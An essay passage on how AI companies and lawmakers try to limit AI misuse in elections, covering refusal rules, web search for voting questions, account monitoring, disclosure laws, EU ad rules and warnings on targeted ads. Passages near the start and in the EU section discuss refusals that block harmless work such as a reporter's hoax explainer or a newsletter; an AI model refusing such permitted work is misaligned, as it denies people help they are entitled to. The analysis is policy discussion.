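Both companies prohibit requests for texts falsely telling voters that their polling place has moved. No honest campaign needs such a text, the harm is serious, and the request is usually easy to recognize.

The objection to a strict rule is that refusing prevents little. A lie about a polling place takes one sentence, and people told such lies long before AI. A model adds more when someone wants the lie in ten languages or a realistic picture of a closed polling station. Strict refusals could also block a reporter explaining a hoax or an election office training its staff to spot one.

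OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ChatGPT was drawing scenes of election interference in a cartoon style, so that people could still make satire but would be less likely to pass the pictures off as photographs. For text, a model can write a clearly labeled example for a training course but refuse to write a message that is ready to send.

OpenAI's ban on demobilization appears to cover even a truthful message arguing that neither candidate deserves a vote, whereas Anthropic bans discouraging voters only "through deception or intimidation". Chatbots had no detectable effect when they tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, so the evidence gives little reason for a ban broader than Anthropic's.

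Even a perfect refusal rule wouldn't stop models from giving out false polling information by mistake, as McQue's report shows chatbots did in 2026. OpenAI now shows ChatGPT users voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, and Anthropic displays a banner linking to the organization's website. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, and they answered the rest from memory. Raising the search rates might protect more voters than further work on refusals.

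### Monitoring accounts

Several of these requests look harmless one at a time, but a company can detect patterns that a model can't, such as an account requesting 5,000 similar letters within a week. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team of investigators, and can warn, slow down or suspend an account. OpenAI also restricts or closes accounts, and since November 2026 it has required prior approval for services that resell direct access to its models.

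*OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, a news item from January 2024, reports that OpenAI cut off Delphi, a startup that had made a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate, had commissioned the chatbot. OpenAI enforced its rule, but the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

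Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in 2026. OpenAI's ban covers the service that Convos and other texting vendors sell. Unless OpenAI has made exceptions for them, they must either use other companies' models or break its rules. Aaron Sheeks, whose company, Akillion, lets customers run their own language models, told NPR that many of his clients were running for office. The ban may have kept OpenAI out of this business without making the business much smaller.

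Monitoring probably works best against large covert operations that depend on a leading model, since they leave a pattern across many requests. Unlike refusals, monitoring also lets a company see campaigns' plans and drafts, and enforce its rules more strictly against one party than the other. If the company published how many political accounts it suspends and why, uneven enforcement would be easier to detect.

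### Disclosure laws and advertising rules

Laws apply to a campaign whichever model it uses, even one running on its own computer. According to NPR, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. In July 2026, New Jersey was considering a requirement to disclose when generative AI is used to give voters election information.

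These laws let voters choose whether to talk to an AI, but probably don't make the conversation less persuasive. Having to disclose a chatbot may also deter campaigns from using one, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people think worse of organizations that use chatbots for outreach. The laws will do less about foreign operations, which are difficult to identify and even more difficult to fine.

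OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill would cover a fake recording of Ortiz if she were running for Congress, but it wouldn't affect truthful messages written for individual voters, so it fits the evidence on tailoring fairly well.

The European Union regulates the use of voters' data instead. Under its regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, online advertisers can use personal data to target political ads only if they collected it from the person themselves, who explicitly agreed to this use. Even with consent, they can't profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Unlike a refusal, these rules apply whether a person or an AI writes the ad.

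Meta and Google responded by ending political ad sales in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. Voters there lost both targeted ads and untargeted ones, which the law still allows. This could hurt new parties most, because established ones already have members, mailing lists and press coverage. AI companies' refusals can also block harmless uses, as when a rule meant to stop mass manipulation prevents Ortiz from getting help with a newsletter.

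### Warnings to voters

Platforms could also tell people when an ad seems to target their personality. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three studies. They recruited British participants who scored especially high or low on openness and showed each one 15 real political ads, ten of which matched their score. Five of the matching ads came with a pop-up warning that the ad seemed written to appeal to the participant. The table shows the effects on how persuasive participants found the ads, on a five-point scale.

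| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the reduction in the last study was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, so they concluded that warnings make no practical difference. But in every study, 0.126 points is more than half the advantage of matching ads. On a simple average, the warnings removed a little under a quarter of that advantage. It would be fairer to conclude that warnings help slightly but leave most of the effect in place.

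The participants only rated the ads, so the studies can't show whether a warning protects anyone from persuasion. Some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. Participants also knew that the researchers had matched the ads to them using surveys they had chosen to take. They might have reacted more strongly to a company that had inferred their personality without asking. Carrella and colleagues suggest that warnings might still make people less likely to click on or share an ad, but they didn't test this.

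This kind of warning also has the practical drawback that the software needs a personality profile of each user to know which ads match their personality. Carrella and colleagues propose running it only with the user's consent, but people who consent are probably already wary of targeted ads. A notice on every political ad explaining how the advertiser chose its audience would reach everyone else, and nobody would need to be profiled to see it.
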